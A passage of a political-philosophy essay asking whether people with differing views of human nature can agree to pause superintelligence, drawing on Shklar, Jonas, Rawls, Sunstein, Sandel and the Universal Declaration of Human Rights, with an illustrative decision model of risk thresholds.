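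Kaufmann, in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*, quotes Shklar's description of an evil "which all of us know and would avoid if only we could". A profile of Shklar on the history website Bunk describes her position as a wager that people may be able to agree on what they want to avoid without agreeing on what is good. This is very close to the claim that agreement on what to avoid is enough for a pause. Shklar would not ask a Franciscan and an atheist computer scientist to resolve their disagreement about the highest good.

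The parallel is weaker in one important respect, because people know cruelty from experience and history, and Shklar wanted political theorists to pay attention to actual cases of it, but nobody has seen a superintelligence escape human control. To share a fear of this, people must first believe a forecast, and they can reject the forecast while still caring about human life.

Shklar's principle also applies to the people who would enforce a pause. She thought that governments cause most of the cruelty and intimidation that people have reason to fear, and that the best protection is to keep dividing political power. Inspectors with authority over computing clusters, and police with authority over research, would have worried her even if she approved of their purpose. Someone who followed her would have to weigh the danger of giving governments these powers against the danger of superintelligence.

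Shklar's theory includes a small account of human nature. Kaufmann points out that she traces fear to people's physical and emotional vulnerability. But someone who believes humans are made in God's image can accept that people are vulnerable, and so can someone who sees them as evolved animals. A transhumanist may hope to cure this vulnerability but will agree that people have it now. If a pause needs only this much agreement about human nature, the coalition already has it.

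### Jonas and the bad forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas looked for an ethics suited to technologies that could destroy or remake humanity. He thought that people perceive evil far more easily than good, and that the perception of evil is also "less given to differences of opinion or taste" (quoted in Ferguson, 2025, *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*). If Jonas was right, a coalition should find it easier to agree on a fear than on a hope. But he called fear only a useful first word in the search for goodness, "not the last word", because people's greatest fears are not always the most justified.

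Hans Jonas argued that when technology puts humanity's future at stake and the outcome is uncertain, decisions should give priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis" (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). If some experts predicted that superintelligence would end disease and others predicted that it would kill everyone, Jonas would have governments act on the second forecast, even if both seemed equally credible. According to Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, scholars generally agree that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, which puts avoiding grave harm ahead of the hope of gain when the science is uncertain.

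Jonas's argument appealed to people who disagreed about other things. Ferguson cites Jonas's recollection that members of all parties invoked his name in the West German parliament, and that the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats each refused to let the other claim him. This shows that people in different parties can accept fear as a reason, but it is weaker evidence that fear leads them to agree on policy, because politicians can quote the same philosopher and still vote for different laws.

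### What the fear protects

Jonas is just as useful to the coalition's critics, because he wrote that people should consult their fears before their wishes "to learn what we really cherish". A parent who panics when a child runs into the road finds out how much the child matters. Fear for humanity ought likewise to reveal what people think is worth keeping about it, which for Jonas was more than survival. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that no one may ever gamble with the "existence or essence of man".

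A superintelligence could end humanity's existence by killing everyone, or it might destroy humanity's essence while keeping everyone alive, healthy and idle. Nobody could tell whether the second had happened without some idea of what that essence is. *Hans Jonas’ Image Theory* (Fossa and Franzini Tibaldeo, 2024) reports Jonas's view that whether the human enterprise is worthwhile "involves the image of man we entertain", and that people must rethink that image in light of what they can now do to themselves. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas observed that all previous ethics took the human condition as "given once for all". Earlier moralists did not have to say which parts of human nature to preserve, because nobody could alter it.

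Even Jonas's case for survival relies on a view of what human beings are. Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, traces his concern for future generations to the question of why human beings should exist at all, which Jonas thought only metaphysics could answer. As Franzini Tibaldeo presents it, Jonas answered that humans can bear responsibility, and that without them the world would have none. Someone who believed that a machine could be responsible might accept this reasoning and let the machine take over.

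The political philosopher Michael Walzer makes a related objection to Shklar in *On Negative Politics*. He argues that if people wanted only to stay alive, the best course would sometimes be to surrender to whatever threatened them. People who resist a tyrant are usually also defending their families, religions, customs and hopes, which differ from place to place even when the tyrants are much alike. Likewise, a superintelligence that seized power and kept everyone comfortable would satisfy people who cared only about survival, but it would horrify most of the coalition.

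Walzer thinks we should probably support people defending a way of life we dislike if their attackers are violent and tyrannical. His example is a hierarchical society, perhaps one in which priests rule lay people, under attack by revolutionary terrorists. He does not conclude that people need a common philosophy before they can defend themselves together, but he denies that the defenders can work out from their fear how to use power once they have it.

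Jonas and Walzer allow for a common defence, but they also give reason to expect the defenders to value different things. Whether those differences matter to the decision to pause depends partly on how likely disaster is.

### How likely does disaster have to be?

A simple model shows how values and forecasts combine. Give a pause the value 0. If someone builds superintelligence and it goes well, the outcome is worth G. If humans lose control of it, the outcome is worth minus L. Let p be the probability of losing control. The expected value of building is then:

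(1 − p) × G − p × L

Pausing is better when this comes out below zero. If G and L are both positive, that happens when:

p > G / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is a person's threshold. It depends only on the ratio of G to L, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change the person's choice.

Now take four imaginary people. All the numbers are illustrations, and no survey or study lies behind them.

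- Anna thinks that even a well-behaved superintelligence would be bad, because it would leave people with nothing worthwhile to do. She sets G at −1 and L at 9.
- Ben would welcome the cures and the wealth, but he thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as success would be good. With G at 1 and L at 9, his threshold is 10%.
- Carol is old, and hopes that a superintelligence could give her centuries of healthy life. Disaster would cost her the few years she expects to have anyway. With G at 4 and L at 1, her threshold is 80%.
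- Dan is a successionist. He would be content if humans kept control and equally content if machines replaced them, so neither outcome is a loss to him. He sets G at 1 and L at −1.

The table shows the expected value of building for each person at three levels of risk. A negative number means the person prefers to pause.

| Person | Pauses when p is | p = 85% | p = 30% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
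| Anna | at any level | −7.8 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Ben | above 10% | −7.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Carol | above 80% | −0.25 | +2.5 | +3.75 |
| Dan | never | +1 | +1 | +1 |

At 85%, three of the four want a pause, despite having very different values. Carol longs for something Anna would refuse even as a gift. The three could sign the same one-sentence statement in good faith, though they would probably quarrel later about when to lift the ban. This is the strongest case for the claim that agreement on what to avoid is enough, because none of them had to persuade the others of anything about human nature.

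Dan still does not join the coalition, even if losing control becomes more probable, because he does not consider that a bad outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer him only by arguing that whatever replaced humanity would be worthless by his own standards too.

When the estimated risk falls to 30%, Carol leaves, though she still thinks loss of control would be just as bad. At 5%, Ben leaves too, and only Anna remains. Those who expect the most from success leave first, so as the estimated risk falls, the coalition increasingly consists of people who object to superintelligence even when it works. Someone who first encountered the coalition at 5% would find a shared view of the good life, and might wrongly suppose that the demand for a pause had always depended on one.

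The four can all support a pause with different estimates of the risk, provided that each person's estimate is above their own threshold. Suppose that Ben puts the risk at 30%, Carol puts it at 85%, and both support a pause. They then study the evidence together and settle on 50%. Ben now supports a pause more strongly, but 50% is below Carol's threshold, so agreeing with Ben about the risk has led her to stop supporting a pause.

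Yudkowsky and Soares write as though p were close to 100%, so their argument hardly depends on anyone's values. At 99%, a person who disliked losing control at all would choose to build only if they thought success was more than 99 times as good as disaster was bad. Scher and colleagues would refuse even a 10% risk of extinction, so they must think disaster is at least nine times as bad as success would be good. Plenty of people would agree, but that is a value judgement Carol has not made.

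Some Americans probably think like Anna, some like Ben and some like Carol. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, opponents of superhuman AI split almost evenly between Anna's "never" and Ben's "not until it is safe", although some who chose "never" may simply doubt that it could ever be safe. Carol's hopes were also common, even though most of the public favours a ban.

Jonas's rule would stop the coalition from shrinking. If no gain could make up for the end of humanity, then L is in effect infinite, the threshold is zero, and a risk of one in a thousand is enough to justify a pause. But a person has to accept a great deal about the worth of humanity before setting L so high. And when every choice carries some risk of extinction, a follower of Jonas would have to compare probabilities like everyone else. For example, humanity might go without superintelligence and then die in a pandemic that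 a superintelligence could have stopped.

### When governments see a prize

The model also shows when Browne's argument should persuade governments. Suppose each of two rivals values a superintelligence under its own control at +4, one under its rival's control at −4, and loss of control at −10, whoever causes it. These figures are also only illustrations.

If both governments think the risk of losing control is 10%, each expects to gain 2.6 by building and to lose 4.6 if its rival builds. The difference, 7.2, is a strong reason to race. If both think the risk is 90%, each expects to lose 8.6 by building and 9.4 if its rival builds. The difference is only 0.8, and both would much rather nobody built. They consider losing control equally bad in both cases, but only in the second do they think it likely enough to outweigh the prize.

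This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about treating superintelligence as a prize, but it also limits what their advice can achieve. Leaders who believe the risk is 10% will see a prize even if nobody describes it as one. To stop them from racing, someone has to change their estimate of the risk or what they expect to happen if the rival wins. Even a government that put the risk at 90% would have a slight reason to build first if it were certain its rival would build, so each government would want proof that the other had stopped.

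### Can a pause be undone?

Supporters of a pause reply to people who think the risk is low that governments can lift an unnecessary pause, but nobody can reverse extinction. Browne ends the RUSI commentary on this point, warning that humanity will get only one chance to avoid destroying itself. It therefore seems sensible to risk an unnecessary pause rather than extinction.

The first version of the model ignores this, because it compares building now with never building. Suppose instead that researchers use the pause to reduce the risk from p to a lower figure, q, and that developers then go ahead. Call the cost of the delay c. Waiting is better than building at once when:

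(p − q) × (G + L) > c

In words, the fall in risk multiplied by everything at stake must be worth more than the delay costs.

This brings some people back. At a 30% risk, Carol would reject a permanent pause, but a pause that could cut the risk to 10% would be worth 0.2 × 5, or 1, to her. She should accept such a pause if she loses less than 1 by waiting, which is a quarter of what she thinks success is worth. Ben, who dropped out at 5%, should accept a pause that cuts the risk to 1% if he loses less than 0.4 by waiting. Dan gains nothing from waiting, since his G and L add up to zero. Anna would like the delay but would not want superintelligence built afterward.

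So the reply is a good one for people who want superintelligence eventually and expect a pause to make it safer. If a pause would not lower the risk, p and q are equal and the benefit disappears. If a ban also stopped the research that makes AI safer, as Dean Ball suggests it might in his complaint about the Statement, Ben and Carol would gain nothing by waiting.

The harm from waiting can also be irreversible. Suppose Carol has an even chance of living to the end of the pause. A superintelligence built afterwards, at 10% risk, would be worth 3.5 to her if she were sure to survive until then, but the chance of dying first halves that to 1.75. Building one now, at 30% risk, is worth 2.5. She should therefore oppose the pause, even if a later government could lift it, because she might die before it did. The same goes for anyone with a fatal illness that a superintelligence might have cured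 in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares could rightly say that this hardly matters if the risk is 85% or more. At lower risks, the answer depends on whose losses count. Someone who thinks mainly of humanity as a whole will see a twenty-year delay as trivial beside the thousands of years that might follow. Jonas thought this way, because he put the continued existence of mankind first. But if your main concern is the people now alive, you will see that many of them would die before the delay ended. People on both sides can dread extinction equally, and no evidence about AI will settle which side is right.

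The institutions that enforce a pause might also be hard to undo. Jonas considered whether only a benign tyranny, or a noble lie like Plato's, could make people live within nature's limits, and critics have called him an authoritarian for it. Dinneen reads those passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing freely before circumstances force them to. Shklar would still have wanted to know who could overrule the inspectors. If a single agency decided whether the danger had passed, and would lose its powers and budget if it said yes, the pause might be much harder to lift than its supporters expect.

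## What kind of agreement can people with different worldviews reach?

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might last for decades. In that time, governments will change, and some people who wanted a pause while they were weak will become powerful. Political philosophers have long asked how people who disagree about God and the good life can live under the same rules for that long, and two of their answers apply to the coalition. John Rawls thought such people could agree on principles of justice. Cass Sunstein thought they often do better to agree on particular decisions without settling the deeper principles.

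### Consensus or truce

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) started from what he called the fact of pluralism, which is that people in a free country will go on holding conflicting worldviews. A government could unite them behind a single worldview only by oppressing them, so a democracy cannot base its laws on Catholicism, Marxism, or even the liberalism of Kant or Mill. Rawls hoped citizens could still endorse the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own worldview.

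Rawls's example has three kinds of citizen. The first follows a religion whose teaching about faith leads to toleration, and supports the basic liberties of a democracy for that reason. The second supports them because she values autonomy, as Kant did, or individuality, as Mill did. The third has no wider theory, but thinks that political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three support the liberties on their merits, so they have an overlapping consensus.

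Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each party keeps only while doing so serves its interests. He compared it to a treaty between two rival states. Sensible negotiators make sure that neither state would gain by breaking the treaty, and that both know this. But each state remains "ready to pursue their goals at the expense of the other" if conditions change.

Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi by asking what the parties would do if the balance of power shifted in their favour. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but either side would have stopped once it became dominant. Each of Rawls's three citizens would keep supporting the basic liberties even if a large majority came to share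 that citizen's worldview.

Strictly, an agreement about one technology can't be an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense, because he meant the term for agreement on principles that govern a society's main political and economic institutions. But his test of whether support would survive a shift in power is still useful. Here, the test is whether a signatory would still want a pause if their political allies gained control of the strongest AI company.

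Someone who feared extinction would probably keep to an agreement even after gaining power. A religious minority stops fearing persecution once it comes to power, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its owners along with everyone else. Rawls thought agreements based on self-interest were fragile, and he associated them with Thomas Hobbes, who appealed to people's fear of death. The fear of extinction is also a Hobbesian motive, but it survives a shift in power better than most interests do. It might fade if people became more confident that a machine could be controlled once they controlled it.

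The fear of concentrated power divides people more sharply. Someone who objects to superintelligence only because billionaires or a foreign government would own it will stop objecting when their own side can own it, while someone who thinks nobody should have so much power will keep objecting. Both could sign the same document and give a journalist the same one-line explanation.

Rawls allowed that a consensus can include some people who are only keeping a truce, if they are few and likely to remain so. The coalition could therefore survive with some opportunists in it. A treaty between the United States and China is a harder case, since it would almost certainly begin as a modus vivendi, or truce. It could still be worthwhile, because Rawls's objection was to basing a constitution on a truce, and rival states may keep a treaty as long as each can see that it wouldn't gain by cheating. But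 for a halt to last several decades, both states would have to keep reaching that conclusion the whole time.

Even an overlapping consensus may be less stable than Rawls hoped. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* argues that such a consensus cannot secure the steady moral support he thought a just democracy needed. Rawls himself claims only that this support will survive a change in power as long as people do not revise their worldviews, and over decades many people will revise theirs.

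### Agreeing without a theory

Sunstein was interested in how judges decide cases when they disagree about basic values. In lectures published as *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he began with John Stuart Mill's remark that people are "more nearly of one nature, than of one opinion about their own nature". Mill concluded that they agree more easily on intermediate principles than on first principles. Sunstein argued that they often agree more easily still on what to do in a particular case.

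He gave the example of protecting endangered species. Some people think we have obligations to species or to nature as such. Others think that rare species help keep ecosystems stable, or hope that obscure ones will yield medicines. A religious believer might add that God made the animals. They can all support the same law without settling which reason is right. Judges do something similar when they agree on who wins a case, and on a narrow reason for it, without sharing a general theory of rights or justice.

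People can also agree on an abstract principle without agreeing on what it requires. As Sunstein says, they know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and they favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Legislators have often created regulatory agencies this way, agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should provide "a margin of safety". Someone who had no part in the agreement then has to work out what the words mean.

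Sunstein calls both agreement on principles and agreement on particular results incompletely theorized agreements, but he mainly recommends agreement on results. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people who disagree about an abstract principle can move to a more particular question and agree there. Rawls was more interested in moving the other way, since people who disagree about particular policies may find that they share a principle. People do move in both directions, and Sunstein does not claim otherwise.

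Sunstein valued agreements on results for several reasons. Judges have many cases and little time, so they cannot settle the nature of liberty before deciding each one. They also have to keep working together, and a judge shows respect for a colleague by not attacking their deepest commitments unless the case requires it. General theories require more of people, and relying on them can be sectarian and arrogant. Agreement on an abstract principle, by contrast, lets a society commit to an aim before anyone knows exactly what it will require.

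He also admitted limits. He thought abstractions properly play a large role in democratic politics and that even courts sometimes need them. He advised leaving other people's principles alone unless they are invidious or obviously confused. He also warned, in a passage quoted in Legal Theory Lexicon's *Overlapping Consensus & Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (2004), that agreement on an abstract principle can "conceal the fact" that people disagree widely about particular cases.

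Unlike the coalition, Sunstein's judges have to reach a decision, and everyone else has to obey it. Signing a statement about superintelligence is voluntary, and nobody has the authority to tell the signatories what they meant.

### An earlier attempt in AI policy

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. At the time, researchers worried about near-term harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, seemed divided from those worried about long-term ones, such as advanced AI that threatened the survival of societies. Stix and Maas thought that people exaggerated this division, but that it could still do damage because policymakers who saw experts quarrelling might treat them as rival interest groups. The paper gave the example of nanotechnology, where a public feud in the early 2000s reduced a complicated field to a caricature and may have weakened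 its political influence.

Stix and Maas advised setting the theoretical dispute aside when it looks intractable and a shared practical problem urgently needs attention. A dispute can count as intractable because nobody knows how to resolve it, or because there isn't time to. They acknowledged that both conditions involve judgements other people might contest. For example, someone who thinks AI is not urgent would have no reason under this advice to set the dispute aside.

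They suggested four areas where both groups could support the same policies:

- norms for publishing AI research that people could misuse;
- international regulation of military AI;
- protection of public debate against AI-generated disinformation;
- protection of citizens against hidden manipulation and control.

Researchers' reasons could differ within each area. On manipulation, for example, one researcher might object to companies that profit from surveillance, while another might fear that a single generation would use AI to impose its values on all later ones.

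These four are easier to agree on than a pause. Rules against disinformation are useful whether or not superintelligence is possible, so the two groups could support them without resolving their disagreement about the future. A prohibition on superintelligence is useful only if somebody might build it. If superintelligence is impossible, banning it does no harm unless the ban also covers useful systems that fall short of it.

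Stix and Maas named three dangers of reaching an agreement without examining the differences behind it. The agreement may be brittle, because people don't know which new question will divide them. It may also end a useful argument too early, when further discussion would have led both groups to prefer a better policy. Finally, a badly worded agreement may cover only vague principles. Their example is "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which they contrast with a certification scheme that names specific safety tests. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", since it discourages people from debating their differences without giving them a policy.

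The division Stix and Maas described has since narrowed, at least in politics. The Pro-Human AI Declaration covers both present and future harms, and its supporters include trade unionists who became involved in AI issues because of present harms. The two sets of concerns have also moved closer in time. In 2021, Stix and Maas cited AI researchers who expected machines with high-level intelligence within five decades. Five years later, Del Schlangen objected that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw models already in use.

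Some scholars still think that talk of superintelligence is a distraction. J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, who study religion, edited a series of essays on AI for the website The Immanent Frame. In their introduction, *Digital intervention*, they write that the "mythic projection of a coming robot God" diverts attention from matters such as the consolidation of corporate power. Another essay on the site, *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), reports a related argument by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru that aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley's engineers would not be a safeguard.

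People who accept these criticisms could still support a pause, since stopping companies from building superintelligence might help if corporate power is the problem. But these critics have less reason to make the prohibition a priority, and they might resent a campaign that gave up rules on present harms to get it.

### The coalition's two documents

The Statement on Superintelligence looks like agreement on a result, since its signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence for widely different reasons. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* describes evangelicals and other Christians who reached much the same result from a religious starting point. They asked the government for guardrails against superintelligence but insisted, "We do not want to see the AI revolution slowing". Team Human's creators, however, want a global slowdown. The two groups could both support a ban on superintelligence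 and then oppose each other on nearly every other AI law.

People who agree on a rule for different reasons tend to disagree about borderline cases, because their reasons affect what they want the rule to cover. Someone who protects rare species because they might yield medicines may not mind losing a beetle that chemists have already studied thoroughly. Suppose a company built an AI that far outperformed people at every kind of office work but could not plan for itself. Someone who feared mass unemployment would want a ban on superintelligence to include it, while someone who feared only extinction might allow it.

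The judges Sunstein describes usually agree on a narrow reason as well as a result, which gives later judges some guidance in the next case. The Statement's unranked list of dangers doesn't provide such a reason, so there is no agreed way to decide what the ban covers.

Agreement can also fail when one person's reason stops applying. If chemists learned to make every useful compound without wild species, people who had cared only about medicines would no longer have a reason to support the law. A reliable way to control superintelligence would remove Stuart Russell's stated reason for a prohibition but not Michael Toscano's. The most serious disputes about the Statement should therefore come when someone proposes to lift the ban.

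The Statement makes a concrete demand, but its exit conditions are abstract, which is likely to make those disputes worse. "Broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in" resemble the regulators' "margin of safety". Two people can support both conditions and disagree about whether a 60% vote in a referendum would be enough, or whether scientists employed by AI companies should count toward the consensus.

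Rawls thought that people who agree on principles must also agree on how to weigh evidence, or their principles are "worthless". He advised them to rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific conclusions. That advice is hard to follow when scientists disagree about how to tell whether a superintelligence is safe. This is a serious problem for the sufficiency claim, but solving it would take a shared standard of proof, which a Franciscan and an atheist could both adopt without agreeing about human nature.

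Much of the Declaration records agreement on abstract principles. Nearly everyone in the coalition can accept that companies should share the gains from AI broadly, but a union official might take this to mean higher wages or public ownership, while a free-market conservative might take it to mean cheaper goods. The principle that AI should not supplant family, friendship and faith communities is also open to interpretation. It could rule out any chatbot that keeps a widower company, or only one that tells him he no longer needs his friends.

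A few of the principles, such as refusing legal personhood to AI, are specific enough to count as results. A Franciscan and a trade unionist might both vote for that clause, the Franciscan because he believes a machine has no soul, and the trade unionist because companies could otherwise blame their machines for the harm they cause.

Disputes about the Declaration are therefore likely to start sooner than disputes about the Statement, as soon as someone turns its abstract language into a bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who signed the Declaration but would not endorse the Sanders–Casar bill, may be an early example. His position resembles that of people who agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, though this is only one case and he may have objected to the bill's details or timing.

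The Declaration's broad principles can hold together the kind of alliance Randi Weingarten wanted, even if no court could ever apply them. Their vagueness is therefore less of a failure than Stix and Maas's warning might suggest, since that warning was about policy proposals. The danger is that people mistake the size of the alliance for agreement on a law.

### Who decides what the words mean?

When an agreement leaves its terms open, somebody has to fill them in. Anna Su, of the University of Toronto, approaches this problem through religious and constitutional history. In *Religion, the constitutional tradition, and AI alignment* (2026), she argues that researchers trying to align AI are asking an old theological question: "How do you bind a powerful being?" She thinks the tradition behind the question still has something to offer.

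She also draws a warning from it. She reports that the historian David Noble found that movements expecting the end of the world tend to bypass institutional procedures, because they think institutions belong to a fallen present that will soon be over. She also cites Erik Davis, a writer on technology and mysticism, who showed how one strand of tech culture gives people with special technical knowledge the authority to interpret events. Scott and Klassen summarise her proposal as a new era of constitutionalism "targeted at machines not kings".

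Constitutions are a model for how the coalition could use abstract terms. People who wrote "due process" or "equal protection" into a constitution did not agree on every case those words would cover, but they could rely on courts, elections and amendments to settle the cases later. The parties to a pause could likewise decide in advance who will judge whether superintelligence is safe, how those judges will be chosen and who can overrule them. Opponents have often found it easier to agree on a procedure than on an outcome, because neither side knows whom the procedure will favour.

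Both of Su's warnings apply to a pause. Someone who expects extinction within a few years may see courts and legislatures as obstacles and support emergency powers that nobody can later withdraw. The demand for a scientific consensus could also leave the decision to the few people who understand the most advanced systems, many of whom work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. The condition of public buy-in offers some protection, but only if there is a procedure for measuring it.

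Su does not think that procedure can replace an account of human nature. In a separate essay, *The Pope’s Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* (2026), she praises *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, for putting human dignity at the centre of the debate, but wishes it had gone deeper into what it means to be human. She borrows Thomas Aquinas's idea that people form virtues by repeated action and lose them through disuse. If people let AI make their decisions, they may lose the prudence and patience they need to judge it.

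This is a reason to care about human nature even if you are interested only in procedure. A constitution depends on citizens and officials who can exercise judgement, and if a pause permitted every AI system short of superintelligence, those systems might still weaken that ability. But people can agree that good judgement is needed without agreeing on where it comes from. For example, an atheist who has stopped practising the piano could understand Aquinas's claim about habit.

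### When a question cannot be set aside

Rawls and Sunstein both advise people to leave their deepest disagreements out of politics where they can. The political philosopher Michael Sandel objected that this is not always possible. In a 1994 review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, he argued that whether it is reasonable to set a moral question aside can depend on the answer to it.

Abortion was one of Sandel's examples. If the Catholic Church is right that a fetus has the same moral status as a child, then toleration and women's equality are much weaker grounds for permitting abortion, since nobody thinks they justify killing children. In Sandel's view, a government that allows abortion while claiming to take no position on the fetus's moral status has implicitly assumed that the Church is wrong.

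Sandel's other example was slavery. In the debates of 1858, Stephen Douglas argued that the United States should take no national position on the morality of slavery and let each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln replied that such neutrality made sense only to someone who did not think slavery was wrong. Sandel reads Douglas as proposing the sort of truce that Rawls's approach seems to recommend, and he thinks Lincoln was right to refuse it.

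Rawls denied that his view would have sided with Douglas. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he held that rejecting slavery is a clear case of securing equal basic liberties. Lincoln could argue against it without theology, using only the political principle that citizens are free and equal. On abortion, Rawls thought that citizens should argue from political values and vote, and that the result would be legitimate law even for those who lost. Catholics could keep arguing against a right to abortion, and the law would not require them to exercise that right.

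He also conceded in 1987 that people cannot always avoid appealing to their deeper convictions. When they cannot, he wanted them to ask "what is the least that must be asserted" and how to put it in the least controversial form. A supporter of a pause might assert only that nobody may kill people, or take away their power to govern themselves, without their consent. Christians, Kantians and most transhumanists can accept this moral claim without agreeing on what a human being is, though a successionist who would sacrifice humanity for a better machine has to reject it.

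Sandel answered Rawls's point about slavery by arguing that the principle that all citizens are free and equal is part of American public life today partly because Lincoln's side won the Civil War. Rawls's method relies on ideas that everyone already shares, which he looked for in the public culture of a democracy. In 1858 the country's institutions accommodated slavery, so Lincoln could not simply have appealed to such ideas.

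His reply therefore helps the coalition with some questions more than others. The public culture of most countries already includes the ideas that mass killing and rule without consent are wrong, and those ideas are enough to oppose a superintelligence that would bring about either. It offers much less guidance about a safe machine that claims to be a person, or about people who want to merge with a machine. If a decision about the pause depended on these cases, its supporters could not settle it by appealing to shared beliefs, and they would have to argue about what human beings are.

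## What happened when earlier agreements left human nature out?

Rawls and Sandel argued mainly about laws within one country. Governments have also had to make rules together while disagreeing about God, property and the purpose of the state. Three such cases bear on a ban on superintelligence. In 1948 the United Nations listed the rights of every human being without explaining where those rights come from. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the danger of nuclear war while each regarded the other's system as a menace. Between 2001 and 2005 nearly every government opposed cloning children, yet they failed to agree on a treaty against it.

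### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration on 10 December 1948. Its thirty articles cover subjects including slavery, torture, fair trials, free speech and education. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, gave the best-known explanation of how people with very different beliefs could accept it. They could agree on the rights, as Lewis (2019) words it, "provided no one asks us why". Maritain thought people could share convictions about what to do while keeping their own theories of the world and of man. He called this "the last refuge of intellectual agreement among men", and believed it was enough to begin a great work.

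Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes Maritain's formal part in drafting the Declaration as brief. UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, had first tried to find a common philosophy. In the spring of 1947 it sent at least 150 questionnaires about the foundations of human rights to thinkers and institutions around the world, and about sixty replied. The anthropologist Mark Goodale recounts in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) that most members of the UN commission drafting the Declaration apparently didn't know about the survey. They voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, to keep UNESCO's report out of the process. They may have resented the intrusion more than the philosophy, but they went on without it. Some scholars later treated the survey as proof that every culture shares the principles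 of human rights, a reading that Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, considers implausible.

The drafters could not avoid the subject of human nature altogether. Soviet delegates disliked the word "individual", while Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the UN's human rights commission, insisted that the individual comes before the state. Michael Novak, who had twice represented the United States at the commission, describes the solution in First Things' *Human Dignity, Human Rights* (1999). Charles Malik of Lebanon proposed "person". The Americans and British could accept it, and Malik pointed out to the others that a person grows up in a family and a community. Novak reads more into the word, including a spiritual capacity to reflect and choose, but a delegate who thought human beings were purely material could vote for it without accepting that.

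The Dominican philosopher Elinor Gardner, in *Nature and Rights*, argues that Maritain misunderstood what the UN had agreed on. He called the rights practical conclusions. For Thomas Aquinas, whom both follow, a practical conclusion applies a general principle to a kind of situation, as in "Give back what someone has entrusted to you." It tells people what to do, but it has exceptions, since nobody should return weapons to a man who will use them against his own country. As Maritain said, people who start from different principles can reach the same practical conclusion.

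Gardner thinks rights are different. The right to free speech belongs to everyone, but by itself it does not require an editor or a censor to do anything. People cite it as a reason for practical conclusions, such as a rule against censoring editorials. The Declaration is therefore a list of abstract principles, and Maritain's explanation does not fit it.

Her clearest example concerns the Nazi doctors who experimented on prisoners. The UN could have banned medical experiments on unwilling people, and it would usually have been easy to tell whether a doctor had broken that rule. Article 5 instead forbids torture and "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". People will disagree about whether those words cover tear gas, sleep deprivation or a parent spanking a child.

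Rights can also conflict. Article 26 supports education that promotes tolerance, but it also gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education. Gardner asks what should happen when parents want to teach intolerance. Someone who believes that parents have a duty to educate and children have a duty to obey will leave the family alone, while someone who sees a human being mainly as an autonomous individual will put the child's future freedom first. Gardner takes the general point from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that people cannot rationally agree on moral rules unless they agree on what is good for human beings. He said that without this agreement they have only "a consensus of moral platitudes".

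Maritain's partial answer was that people share a human nature even when they disagree about what it is, and that it inclines them towards the same basic moral rules. This would explain why Christians, Communists and secular humanists reacted alike to the concentration camps. If he was right, people may not need a shared *account* of human nature, because the nature itself helps them agree. Gardner replies that human beings have selfish inclinations as well as compassionate ones. Friedrich Nietzsche thought the compassionate ones were a danger to humanity, and the fact that people have them does not by itself show that he was wrong.

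The history since 1948 partly supports Gardner. The International Planned Parenthood Federation says abortion is a basic human right, while its opponents say it violates the rights of the unborn, and the Declaration cannot settle the dispute. About 161 countries had ratified the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights when Gardner wrote, but many had attached exceptions.

But the missing account of human nature explains fewer of the Declaration's failures than she suggests. She mentions Rwanda and the Balkans, but Western governments could see without a theory of human nature that the massacres there violated the Declaration. They failed to intervene because they were unwilling, and the Declaration, which is not a treaty, did not oblige them to act. A shared account would not settle all of her hard cases either. Parents who agree that a child bears the image of God still disagree about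 spanking. Courts and legislatures regularly decide such questions without agreeing on what a human being is, and their decisions guide practice even if the losers keep objecting.

The Declaration's most striking success came a generation later. In 1975 the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Helsinki Accords, which restated many of the Declaration's principles, and official Communist newspapers published the text. Novak recalls that dissidents learned of rights they did not know they had and waved the clippings at their leaders. He believes this helped to discredit the Soviet system. He was not a neutral observer, and the Soviet Union had many other weaknesses, but the method could have worked because dissidents could point to their government's signature without having to convince officials of anything about human dignity.

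Novak also thinks the Declaration was less abstract than it looks. He reads nearly every article as a "don't" written in positive language and prompted by a recent abuse. The exceptions are the articles on work, social security and living standards, which he regards as goals. He and Gardner are closer than they first appear, because both would expect an agreement to guide people best when it forbids something specific.

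### The hotline and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

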